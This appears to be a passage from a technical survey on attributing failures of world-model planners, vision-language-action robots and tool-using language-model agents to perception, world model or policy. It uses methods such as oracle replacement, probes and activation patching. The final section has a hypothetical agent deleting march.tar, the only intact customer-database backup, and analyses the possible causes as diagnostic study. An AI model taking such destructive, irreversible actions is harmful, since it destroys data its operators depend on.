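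The same comparison works for a single decision. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) restored the simulator at the relevant moment in failed Cube runs. In one run, the chosen plan left the block 10.00 cm from the goal, while another candidate would have brought it within 1.49 cm. Yet the encoded image of the worse outcome had the lower cost (207.37 against 345.24). The failure in another run was a prediction error. The better plan had the lower cost when the real outcomes were compared (81.32 against 227.16), but the higher cost when the predicted outcomes were compared (55.00 against 2.87).

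Zeng and colleagues attribute the first failure to the encoder. The costs alone don't establish that, because a different distance measure on the same vectors might have ranked the outcomes correctly. Their third case is clearer evidence of a perception fault. The run failed when they changed only the colours and textures of the scene, and succeeded when they restored the original appearance for just the first planning step.

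A probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a vector, can help separate encoding from prediction. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, a 2026 case study in a driving simulator, used one to detect obstacles. Its AUC, the probability of ranking a random state with an obstacle above one without, was 0.85 on states inferred from observations. On imagined states, it fell to 0.71 over 15 steps. The encoding therefore contained information about obstacles, but the signal faded during prediction. The information may not have disappeared completely, because a probe can also fail when imagined vectors differ in form from those it was trained on.

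### A shared shift and action-specific differences

Prediction error can be large without affecting the choice. To see why, take $K$ candidates that start from the same state. Let $z_j$ be the encoded real outcome of candidate $j$, $p_j$ its predicted outcome and $e_j=p_j-z_j$ the error. The average error $\bar{e}$ is a shift that all the candidates share. Writing each error as $e_j=\bar{e}+(e_j-\bar{e})$, squaring and averaging gives

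$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j\|e_j\|^2=\|\bar{e}\|^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_j\|e_j-\bar{e}\|^2+\frac{2}{K}\Bigl\langle \bar{e},\sum_j(e_j-\bar{e})\Bigr\rangle.$$

The last term is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. The squared error therefore splits exactly into the shared shift and the errors in the differences between actions.

Suppose a robot moves along a line and has two possible actions, which really lead to positions 1 and 3. The first action is better if the goal is at 0, and the second is better if the goal is at 5. The table shows what the robot would do with each of three world models.

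| Predicted positions | Squared error from the shift | Squared error from the differences | Choice with goal at 0 | Choice with goal at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 25 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 2.5 and 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 7.5 and 6.5 | 25 | 2.25 | Wrong | Right |

With the goal at 0, the first model has more than ten times the error of the second, but it leads to the right choice because it preserves the order of the two outcomes. The second model reverses that order.

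A shared shift isn't always harmless, though. With the goal at 5, the first model places the first action at 6, right next to the goal, and the second at 8, so the robot picks the wrong one. In general, a shift $\bar{e}$ changes the difference in cost between candidates $i$ and $j$ by

$$2\,\langle \bar{e},\,p_i-p_j\rangle.$$

Here the shift changes the difference in cost by $2\times5\times(6-8)=-20$, wherever the goal is. With the goal at 0, the real difference is $1-9=-8$, and the shift makes it $-28$, which still favours the first action. With the goal at 5, the real difference is $16-4=12$, and the shift makes it $-8$, which reverses the choice. In a space with many dimensions, the shift can be at right angles to the differences between candidates, in which case it changes no choice, however large it is.

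The third model has both errors. With the goal at 0, correcting the shift removes 92% of its squared error but leaves the choice wrong, while correcting the differences removes only 8% but makes the choice right. With the goal at 5, the two errors cancel, so the choice is right, and correcting either error alone would make it wrong.

Min and colleagues looked for this pattern in four kinds of world model on the same four tasks, with 256 new starting states per task. The shared shift accounted for most of the squared error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences produced a better ranking and better top candidates than correcting only the shift, even though it left more error. Correcting only the shift was not clearly better on either measure in any combination, but many of the comparisons were too uncertain to show which correction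 was better.

An earlier sample of 64 starting states includes an extreme case on the Reacher task with DINO-WM, a model that predicts the features of a pretrained image network.

| Part corrected | Squared error removed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.633 |
| Shared shift | 92.4% | 0.635 |
| Differences between actions | 7.6% | 0.836 |
| Both | 100% | 0.700 |

Correcting both parts was worse than correcting the differences alone. The goal score is probably imperfect here too, and the shift happened to compensate for some of its faults.

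These results don't mean that developers should always work on the differences first. Correcting the differences uses far more information than correcting the shift, because it requires 300 true vectors per starting state instead of one. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, where the simulator carried out the average of the 30 best sequences, correcting the shift worked better on PushT and Reacher.

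Which error is larger also depends on the actions compared. When Min and colleagues used four different actions per start instead of 300 candidates from a search, the differences made up most of the error in 15 of 16 combinations. That may be because the final candidates of a search share much of their outcome.

It is also unclear whether training can turn this diagnosis into better control. One training method reduced the error in the differences on Reacher by 8.44%, but the planner's success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5.

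### Replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones

An experimenter can replace the predictor with the simulator instead of correcting part of each prediction. The planner then gets the true outcome of every candidate. If it still fails, prediction errors can't be the only obstacle.

*IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this with LeWorldModel and kept the encoder, the score and the number of candidates unchanged. Over 600 episodes per task, success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube and fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on TwoRoom, where the difference is small enough to be chance. In 127 of the 139 remaining failures on Cube and 86 of the 87 on TwoRoom, neither of the two recorded planning steps included a candidate sequence that reached the goal.

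Gao and colleagues conclude that search was the bottleneck. Their best evidence is a second intervention, in which they kept the learned predictor and the score but started the search from a similar demonstration. This raised success to 88.3% on Cube and 98.2% on TwoRoom.

The evidence that the score was sound is weaker. When at least one candidate reached the goal, the score ranked a successful one first at least 95.6% of the time. But in those cases about 93% to 95% of all candidates reached the goal, so a random pick would have done nearly as well. A bad score can also prevent good candidates from appearing, because CEM uses the score to decide where to draw the next ones.

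*Modeling What Changes* (2026) used the same kind of replacement and reached the opposite verdict. The task was to push one of three objects to a goal. The planner solved every episode with the true dynamics and none with either of two learned models, so the fault on this task lay in the world model rather than in the search or the score. The planner had queried the models on situations unlike their training data, and one model predicted that objects would move 5 to 10 cm without anything touching them. New training data and input features raised the other model's success rate to 23%, which was not clearly better than the 15% for random actions.

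In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) also removed the encoder from the test. On 16 robot-arm tasks, they gave the planner the real simulator and scored each candidate plan by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. The planner, which looked five steps ahead, succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when it was twenty steps away. With the learned world model, it succeeded in 40% of episodes at twenty steps, so a better predictor would have improved the result at that distance by almost nothing.

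The score counts getting closer to the goal as progress, but a robot hand may have to move away from an object's destination to grasp the object first. If the planner looks only five steps ahead, its plans include this detour but end before the benefit appears. When Alrasheed and colleagues supplied intermediate targets five steps apart, taken from an expert's run, success on distant goals with the learned model rose from 30% to 76%.

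### Telling search from scoring

Replacing the dynamics doesn't show whether the score would have picked a good plan if the search had found one. To find out, an investigator can give the score a plan that is known to work. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, used tasks whose goal came from a recorded demonstration, so that the demonstrated actions $\bar{a}$ were a known solution. For a failed task in which the planner evaluated a set of candidates $\mathcal{C}$, they speak of a search failure if

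$$c(\bar{a})<\min_{a\in\mathcal{C}}c(a).$$

In that case, the planner would have chosen the solution if it had found it. Otherwise, at least one candidate scored at least as well as the solution, which they call a scoring failure.

| Task | World model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall (going through a door) | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
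| Metaworld (robot arm) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld (robot arm) | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa (kitchen robot) | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa (kitchen robot) | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

On Wall, the known solution was a scripted path through the door. For a separate set of PushT tasks, Jia and colleagues ran 900 candidates per task in the simulator. Of 20 failures, only three had a successful candidate among the 900, and these were the same three that the test had labelled as scoring failures.

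A "scoring failure" in this sense can still come from the world model, because the planner computes the cost from predictions. When Jia and colleagues applied the cost to real outcomes on Metaworld, it separated successful from failed plans well, with an AUC of 0.94. When they applied it to predicted outcomes, the AUC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The cost itself was sound, so under the three-way division these failures belong mainly to the world model, not the policy.

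The distinction matters because a larger search helps with one kind of failure and can aggravate the other. If each predicted cost is the real cost plus a random error, the lowest of many predicted costs tends to belong to a candidate that the model overrates. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. For $N$ fixed candidates with independent errors of typical size $\sigma$, the real cost of the chosen plan exceeds the best available by at most

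$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

on average. With small errors, the planner can hardly go wrong by considering more candidates. With large ones, each extra candidate is another chance to be misled.

Quadrupling the number of candidates raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, it lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. The contrast was less clear for JEPA-WM, which improved from 68 to 70 on PushT and from 27 to 34 on Metaworld.

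The verdict can also change while the task stays the same. Jia and colleagues degraded DINO-WM's predictor on PushT by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Scoring failures made up 22% of all failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. Search failures with one planner and model on PushT therefore don't show that other planners and models will fail the same way on that task.

### A score that stops measuring distance

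Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, blames the score in a stricter sense. He studied a copy of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The predictor seemed good enough, since its error after 75 steps was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead.

The encoder had also kept the necessary information, since a linear probe recovered the agent's position from the vectors almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). But the distance between two vectors stopped growing once the positions were about 80 units apart, and beyond about 120 units it shrank. An agent far from the goal could therefore lower its cost by moving further away. *Beyond a Single Latent Space* (Zhao, Yue et al., 2026) describes a similar loss of contrast between distant states and notes that it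 can spoil the ranking even when every prediction is accurate.

Singh then changed only the score. Using the distance between the decoded positions raised success on the far goals from 26% to 88%. Using a score trained to estimate the number of steps between two images raised it to 98%. The learned score measured spatial distance less accurately, but it was 24% higher for pairs of positions on opposite sides of the wall. The agent needs that difference because it has to walk round to the door to get from one side to the other.

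This is about as direct as evidence against a planning objective gets, though it comes from one simple environment with one training run per model. Even here, the predictor affected how well each repair worked. On the original developers' version of LeWorldModel, whose predictions were less accurate, the decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70%, while the learned score raised it only to 34%. The learned score worked poorly on imagined vectors that had drifted from those of real images.

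A score can also evaluate a plan at the wrong step. Many planners imagine a fixed number of steps, carry out only the first few and then plan again. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, a 2026 workshop paper, points out that plans are usually scored by their last imagined step, which the robot may never carry out. Scoring the last step the robot would carry out before planning again repaired the failures on PushT and TwoRoom, so the apparent world-model errors were partly due to scoring the wrong step.

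### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the distance to the goal. Jia and colleagues deliberately used tasks that the planner could complete within the steps it imagined. Singh found that the score was at fault when goals usually lay beyond those steps, but the same planner did well on nearby goals with the original score. Alrasheed and colleagues produced both results with one planner by changing the distance to the goal.

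The experiments also hold different things fixed. On TwoRoom, Gao and colleagues got the planner to succeed with better starting candidates and the old score, while Singh did so with a better score and the old search. The two studies used different test episodes, but both explanations could be right even for the same failure. A better score can lead the search to a good plan from far away, and a good starting plan reduces the need for the score to work at a distance. Correcting either fault can then be enough, so a team that tests only one correction will attribute the failure to the fault it corrected.

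A log of what the robot did is not enough to divide the blame for a failure between its world model and its planner. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves this for a planner that is fully known. The paper attributes to the world model however much the planner's results would improve if it planned with the true world instead of its model, and attributes any remaining shortfall to the planner. The proof constructs a range of possible worlds that produce exactly the same episodes, however many one records, but for which the correct split differs.

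Suppose a delivery robot always takes corridor A, although either corridor B or corridor C is a minute faster. Its planner compares only A and B, and its world model predicts that B is slow. If B is the faster one, the error is in the world model, because a correct prediction would have sent the robot there. If C is faster, the error is in the planner, because it never considers C. In both cases, the robot's log shows a thousand trips through A, and the world model may have predicted all of them perfectly. An engineer could find out which component is wrong by sending the robot once through each of the other corridors.

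## Finding components inside an end-to-end network

The latent world models above still have a separate encoder, predictor and planner. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is instead one large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually take a network pretrained on images and text and train it further on recordings of people operating a robot. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) write in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* that this design blurs the usual boundaries between perception, planning and control.

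If a delivery robot of this kind drives into a glass door, an investigator who blames perception could mean several things. She might mean that the robot lacks the capability to name the door when someone asks what is ahead. She might mean that nothing inside the network distinguishes a closed door from an open corridor. Or she might mean that something in the image, such as low sun on the glass, kept the robot from stopping. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

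### Networks with readable intermediate outputs

Some end-to-end driving networks produce a list of detected objects as an intermediate step in planning a path, so the methods for modular systems still partly apply. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examines simulated collisions of one such network, DiffusionDrive. It counts the other vehicle as detected if the network found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. By this measure, the network had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of the collisions. Raising the threshold from 30% to 70% of the time lowers that share from 97.8% to 89.3%, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of threshold.

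The paper's conclusion that planning is the bottleneck seems premature, because a network can detect a car and still forecast its path wrongly. Detection was best when the other vehicle came from the side, yet half of those episodes still ended in a collision, which a bad forecast would explain about as well as a bad plan.

Swapping the planner gives stronger evidence of which component is at fault. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) keeps UniAD's perception fixed and replaces its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners, which plan a path from UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road masks. Nine of them drove better than UniAD's own planner. In one scene, UniAD's planner hit a car after four seconds, while the best textbook planner went round it on the left. Both planners received the same objects and forecasts, so the fault in that scene lay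 in the policy.

### Judging capabilities by behaviour

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) test agents that follow written directions through simulated homes, such as walking from the kitchen to a bedroom. Their method, CanTest, divides an agent into four capabilities. Memory belongs to the world model in the three-way division, and planning and decision both belong to the policy. CanTest has an oracle for each capability:

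| Capability | Agent's output | What CanTest compares it with | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Labels and boxes for objects in view | Output of an image-recognition model | 83.53–85.83% |
| Memory | Description of what it has passed | Record of the views along its route | 81.30–83.64% |
| Planning | Planned route | Remaining route of an expert with a full map | 86.41–89.71% |
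| Decision | Next action | Next action in the agent's own plan | 94.90–96.69% |

The perception error at step $t$, for $N$ objects in view, is

$$\epsilon^{p}_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(d_{t,n}-\mathrm{IoU}_{t,n}\bigr).$$

Here $d_{t,n}$ is the difference in meaning between the agent's label and the expected one, which a language model rates from 0 to 1. $\mathrm{IoU}_{t,n}$ is the area where the two boxes overlap, divided by the area they cover together. The error is −1 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch. The planning error is

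$$\epsilon^{pl}_t=1-\mathrm{nDTW}\bigl(\tau^{pl}_t,\;\tau^{gt}_{t,\dots,n}\bigr),$$

where nDTW measures how closely the agent's planned route $\tau^{pl}_t$ follows the expert's remaining route $\tau^{gt}_{t,\dots,n}$ in place and order.

CanTest replaces each wrong output with the expected one, lets the agent continue from there, and picks the earliest error whose correction leads to success. This rule can produce ties because it compares only the steps at which errors occur, and all four capabilities act at every step. If a missed door and the resulting bad route both occur at step 9, and correcting either would save the run, the rule doesn't determine which capability to blame.

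The last column of the table shows how often a failure went away when Chen and colleagues replaced the output of the blamed capability. They take the high rates as evidence that the oracles are accurate. But high rates are expected, because CanTest blames a capability only if the same kind of replacement has already turned the failure into a success. The rates show that the repair can usually be repeated, but not that the blamed capability was defective.

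The planning oracle is the weakest of the four, because the expert has a map of the whole building and the agent does not. If the agent misses a glass door and plans a route through it, the plan is sensible given what the agent detected. But the expert's route goes round the door, so CanTest records a planning error. Substituting that route makes the run succeed because it contains the information that perception failed to supply. MoDitector avoided this problem by judging each module on the input it received, and CanTest's decision oracle does the same when it compares an action with the agent's plan. The planning oracle would likewise need an expert that plans from the agent's representation of the building.

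The problem also affects planning. In Chen and colleagues' example of a planning failure, the agent took a long route and ran out of steps. Whether it planned badly depends on whether it could have found out about the shorter route.

CanTest also searches for instructions that make an agent fail, and gives less weight to capabilities that have already caused many failures. For one agent, ApexNav, it attributed about 72 failures to perception, 66 to memory, 53 to planning and 60 to decision. The search partly causes this even spread, so the counts are weak evidence of how often each capability would fail in ordinary use.

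### Right names and right actions

CanTest needs an agent that outputs labels, memories and plans. If a model produces only words and movements, a tester can ask it to name the obstacle and compare its answer with the success of its action. In *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with seven vision-language models that steered a simulated drone or four-legged robot. An action counted as successful if the predicted movements reached the goal without a collision. The table gives percentages of all routes.

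| Model | Right name, success | Wrong name, success | Right name, failure | Wrong name, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 23.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3 | 39.7 | 12.8 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9 | 33.2 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.5 | 37.6 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Idefics3-8B | 14.9 | 40.4 | 10.4 | 34.2 |
| Molmo2-8B | 4.8 | 24.1 | 9.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 4.5 | 20.1 | 16.7 | 58.7 |

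Naming the obstacle correctly has very little to do with getting past it. Idefics3 succeeded on 59% of the routes where it named the obstacle correctly and on 54% of those where it named it wrongly. On 40.4% of all routes, it named the obstacle wrongly and still succeeded. The two success rates differ by at most seven percentage points for all seven models, and Llama-3.2 succeeded more often when it named the obstacle wrongly.

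A model that misnames an obstacle may still act correctly for harmless reasons. It may detect that something is in the way without being able to tell a barricade from a fence, and a low barrier doesn't matter to a drone. But then the name is a poor measure of the perception that guides the movement, so Hu and colleagues' table can't be used to sort failures into perception and planning. They label a right name followed by a failed action "pure planning failure" in the table, but caution in the text that the four groups are outcome categories and that a model may name an obstacle correctly while misjudging where it is.

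Labels based only on watching the robot are even less precise. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, assign each failed trial of a low-cost robot arm one main failure type and group the types into "semantic" and "execution" failures. An unstable grasp counts as an execution failure. But when a gripper closes beside a pen, the arm may have moved imprecisely or the network may have misjudged the pen's position, and both look the same on video.

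A model's failure to mention an object is also ambiguous evidence about what it perceived. *HumanCLAW* (2026), a benchmark for models that control a simulated body, counts a perception lapse when the target is in view and the model does not acknowledge it. These lapses made up 23% of the failures in one breakdown. The network may still have contained information about the target, and finding out would require examining its internals.

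### Reading information with a probe

To find out whether a layer contains information about a door, an investigator runs the network on many images with and without one and records the layer's activations, the numbers it passes on to later layers. She then trains a probe on them, usually a formula as simple as

$$\hat{y}=\sigma(w^\top h+b).$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the numbers she fits, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. She does not change the network. If the probe is accurate on new images, the layer contains information about the door. If the probe is inaccurate, the layer may lack that information or hold it in a form this formula can't detect.

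An accurate probe does not show that the robot's movements depend on the information it decodes. The weights $w$ belong to the probe, and the network's later layers may not use the pattern that $w$ picks out.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a driving model that comes close to the glass-door case. Its experiments used pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether there was a hazard on the road. A probe on the model's visual activations reliably distinguished the two. Yet in every scene with a hazard 8 to 12 metres ahead, the planned path ran into the space the hazard occupied. At 8 metres, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late. In real recordings, the planned travel distance followed the car's current speed much more closely than it followed the distance to the obstacle.

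This may well be a policy fault, but the probe tested only whether a hazard was present. To stop in time, the model also needs to represent how far away the hazard is, and a network can represent a hazard's presence without its distance. If the distance is missing or badly wrong, perception is still at fault. A probe for distance would help decide between the two.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for instructions. They kept a tabletop scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. Across four policies in simulation, the robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, behaved similarly on real robots. In both policies, a probe identified the newly named object almost perfectly.

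The probe result is less surprising than it sounds, because Jiang and colleagues applied the probe to the activations at the words of the instruction, which include the object's name. The result shows that the network had not lost the name altogether, but not whether it linked the name to the right object on the table. In one example, they changed "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce", and the attention from the target's name (a measure of which parts of the image it draws on) stayed on the tomato sauce. Failing to match the name to the object would be a perception error, while matching them correctly and still reaching for the familiar object would be a policy error. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found the causal mechanism.

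### Replacing activations

Activation patching tests whether activations affect behaviour by changing them. Suppose the delivery robot stops at a glass door with a strip of tape on it but drives into the same door without tape. The investigator proceeds as follows:

1. She runs the network on the taped door and records its activations.
2. She runs it on the bare door.
3. She runs it on the bare door again, but replaces some activations at one layer with those from the taped door.
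4. She checks whether the robot now stops.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, write the effect at layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathrm{AcP}(\ell)=M\bigl(a_\ell\leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\bigr)-M\bigl(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\bigr),$$

where $M$ scores the network's output, "clean" stands for the taped door and "corrupt" for the bare one.

This resembles oracle replacement, but the substitute comes from another run and nobody has checked that it is correct. If all information passes through a layer and the investigator replaces every activation in it, the rest of the calculation must repeat the taped run exactly, so she learns nothing when the robot stops. She learns more by replacing only the activations at the image positions. If the robot then stops, the later layers can respond to a door when the visual information arrives in the right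 form, which suggests that the fault is earlier.

Even a partial patch may copy the other run's answer. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), which applies patching to errors of vision-language models, guards against this by pairing only cases with different correct answers. For the robot, the investigator could take activations from a run where the correct move was to turn left and insert them into a failed run where the correct move was to turn right. If the robot then turns right, the patch can't have copied that turn from the other run.

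In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) extended patching to whole robot runs. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then inserted them at every step while the robot faced another scene with another instruction. The robot followed the movements of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. A real arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. With random changes of the same size, it switched in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded place, the arm went to the old place in all 50 runs.

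Grant and colleagues conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed positions, which would explain why such robots fail when someone shifts an object slightly. The patching results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the team inserted the activations into the last two of the 18 layers that generate movement, where the network has probably already determined most of the movement. Replaying those activations should send the arm to the old position whether or not the network normally takes the object's position into account. Without the patch, the arm did go to the object's new position.

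Their comparison of two parts of a smaller model, SmolVLA, is more useful for attribution. Patching the part that generates movement tended to send the arm to the wrong place, while patching the part that processes images and language tended to make it stall. This suggests a rough division within the model between choosing a goal and carrying it out. That division does not match the one between perception, world model and policy, because the part that processes images and language handles both perception and the choice of goal.

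*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) gets closer to separating a world-model fault from a policy fault. It uses probes to find where driving networks represent a nearby vehicle's future path, then edits that representation. Some edits made the other vehicle's path cross the car's own, and others corrected a wrong prediction in a failed run. Across both kinds of edit, the car's internal plan changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases for three types of network. The predictions therefore influence the plans, though in more than a third of cases the plan did not change. These counts rely on a second probe to read the plan, and a changed plan doesn't show that the car would have avoided the failure.

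Exact patching needs a fresh run for every place in the network. A cheaper method, attribution patching, estimates the effect from the gradient of the score:

$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell)\approx\bigl(a_\ell^{\text{clean}}-a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\bigr)^{\top}\nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}}M.$$

This takes two runs and one backward pass for all layers together, but it assumes that the score changes linearly between the two activations. Wulff and Cangelosi altered a robot's instructions and compared the estimates with exact patching. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. For reversed directions such as "left" and "right", the estimate for π0.5 had the wrong sign. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), a study of a driving network, uses the estimate only to shortlist candidates, then tests each one exactly, which seems the sensible approach.

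*VLA-Trace* (2026) blocks attention between parts of a network to see which connections a robot needs. It warns against equating the resulting failures with natural ones. If a robot crashes when someone disables its visual pathway, it needs that pathway, but its earlier crash may have had another cause.

### Removing a corruption from the input

Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, leave the network's components aside and ask which disturbance in the image raised the risk of failure. Let $s$ be the undisturbed scene and instruction, $c$ the list of corruptions present, and $r(c;s)$ the probability of failure. The benefit of removing corruption $k$ is

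$$\Delta_k(c;s)=r(c;s)-r(c^{\setminus k};s),$$

where $c^{\setminus k}$ is the same list without $k$. If a robot fails 90% of the time in fog and blur but 30% of the time in blur alone, removing the fog is worth 0.6.

Measuring fog's effect on the risk directly would take many runs of the same scene with and without fog. Sobolewski and colleagues instead trained a model to estimate it from one image and the instruction. SigLIP, a fixed image-and-text encoder, converts the image and instruction into numbers. From these, the model computes a scene vector $z_s$ and a corruption vector $z_c$, which has a separate block for each corruption. It then uses both vectors to predict the risk $\hat{r}(z_c;z_s)$. To estimate the risk without fog, the model sets the fog block to zero and repeats the prediction.

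This works only if zero stands for "no fog" and the scene vector doesn't also contain the fog. If the scene vector did contain it, the risk estimate could stay high after the fog block was set to zero. Training therefore pushes each block towards zero when its corruption is absent, strips information about corruptions from the scene vector, and compares predictions after a corruption is removed with average predictions for images that lack it. The separation was incomplete, because a probe on the scene vector could still detect corruptions with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

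OpenVLA and π0.5 were tested in simulation with altered lighting, tables and camera views, and with added objects, blur and fog, alone and in combination. The results table shows the average error in the estimated benefit, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | OpenVLA, one corruption | OpenVLA, several | π0.5, one corruption | π0.5, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobolewski and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.019 | 0.064 |
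| Same method, using the policy's activations | 0.104 | 0.117 | 0.048 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.332 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.246 | 0.308 | 0.405 | 0.310 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.245 | 0.292 | 0.336 | 0.307 |

The comparison with the vision-language judges is somewhat unfair. The judges scored each corruption's responsibility from 0 to 10, and the experimenters rescaled these scores and compared them with a difference in probability. The judges also had only a few example images, while the trained model had learned from about 1,500 episodes of the same policy. A fairer measure is how much benefit is lost by fixing the corruption a method ranks first instead of the best one. For OpenVLA the loss was 0.011 with the trained model and 0.098 with the best judge, and for π0.5 it was 0.005 and 0.026. So the judges usually picked a useful repair, especially for π0.5, but the trained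 model did better.

The true values in this test are average differences in failure rate for each combination of corruptions. The test therefore can't show whether the estimate was right for any single episode, which is what an investigator of one crash wants to know.

Some corruptions had to be removed together to lower the risk substantially. When both the lighting and the camera view were altered for OpenVLA, removing the lighting change alone lowered the estimated risk by 0.04, and removing the view change alone lowered it by 0.19. Removing both lowered it by 0.86, close to the measured reduction of 0.85. As with the overdetermined brake, the scores for single repairs make both disturbances look minor. The risk model can find such pairs because it can set two blocks to zero at once.

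The method covers only corruptions labelled in the training data. It can flag an image as unlike anything in those data, but it can't estimate the effect of removing an unknown corruption. Clean glass would be a hard case because the image isn't corrupted.

A large removal benefit also does not show that perception is defective. The most accurate version of the model doesn't use the policy's activations, so its output gives no evidence about where inside the policy the harm arises. Suppose the delivery robot hits the glass door in low sun, but not after someone draws a blind. The removal benefit could be the same in each of three cases. The glare may have erased the door from the image, in which case the robot needs another sensor. If a person can still see the door in the image but no probe can find it in the network, perception is more likely at fault. If a probe does find the door and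 its distance, the investigator should patch in activations from the run with the blind drawn, to see whether the layers that produce movement respond to them.

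## Perception, world model and policy in a tool-using language-model agent

The robot networks above turn camera images into movements. A language-model agent mostly reads text, and its actions are tool calls, such as opening a file, querying a database or sending an email. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input at each step, runs the calls and returns the results.

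Suppose a company asks such an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes march.tar, the only intact backup of the customer database. A newer file, april.tar, is incomplete because the backup program crashed while writing it. The mistake could have started in at least six places.

| Source | What it covers | How the agent could lose the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reading prompts, screens and tool results | It misreads the crash message in the backup log as a success message. |
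| World model | What it takes to be true of files, accounts, users and tools, including its notes and summaries | It reads the log correctly but later assumes that both backups are complete. |
| Policy | Choosing the next call | It has noted that only march.tar is intact, and deletes it because it is the largest file. |
| Tool | The data that a call returns | A checking tool wrongly reports that april.tar is intact. |
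| Harness | What reaches the model | The harness drops the user's message about keeping march.tar. |
| Instruction | What the user asked for | The user writes "delete the old backup" and means a file on another server. |

A single network performs the functions in the first three rows, so an engineer could not replace perception, world model or policy separately. Distinguishing them still helps in choosing a repair. A clearer log format might prevent the misreading, but it would not stop an agent that knew which backup was intact from deleting it.

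Part of the agent's world model is stored outside the network, in plain-language notes and summaries. An investigator can correct one line of those notes and rerun the agent, which is much easier than editing the vectors of a latent world model.

### Hard cases at the boundaries

Long runs produce more text than a model can take in, so many harnesses replace older messages with a summary. Suppose the agent correctly writes in the summary that a backup is complete, but another program later damages the file. When the agent relies on the summary, its picture of the server is out of date. This is a world-model error rather than a perception error, because the agent read the summary correctly.

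If the backup was never complete, the source error is instead in the step that produced the summary. The investigator then needs the original log to tell whether the agent misread the log or summarised it wrongly.

The boundary between perception and policy is hard to draw when the agent chooses what to read. If the crash message is on line 3,000 of the log and the agent requests only the first 50 lines, it will miss the message even if it reads those lines correctly. This is a policy error because the agent chose the wrong call, though it looks like a perception error.

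A skipped check is the hard case when deciding whether the world model or the policy is at fault. Testing april.tar before deleting the other file might have taken a few seconds. The agent's world model was overconfident if it was certain that april.tar was complete, and its policy was reckless if it thought the file was only probably complete, but the tool calls in the log are the same in both cases.

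### Causes outside the model

An investigator can separate the model's errors from errors in the surrounding system by judging the model on the input it received, as MoDitector does with driving modules. An agent that trusts a false result from a normally reliable tool is wrong about the server but may have acted reasonably. If an earlier result contradicted the false one, the agent is partly at fault.

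Dropped context is easy to mistake for carelessness. The user's chat still shows the message about keeping march.tar, so the agent seems to have ignored it. Only a record of the exact text the model received at that step can show that the message was missing.

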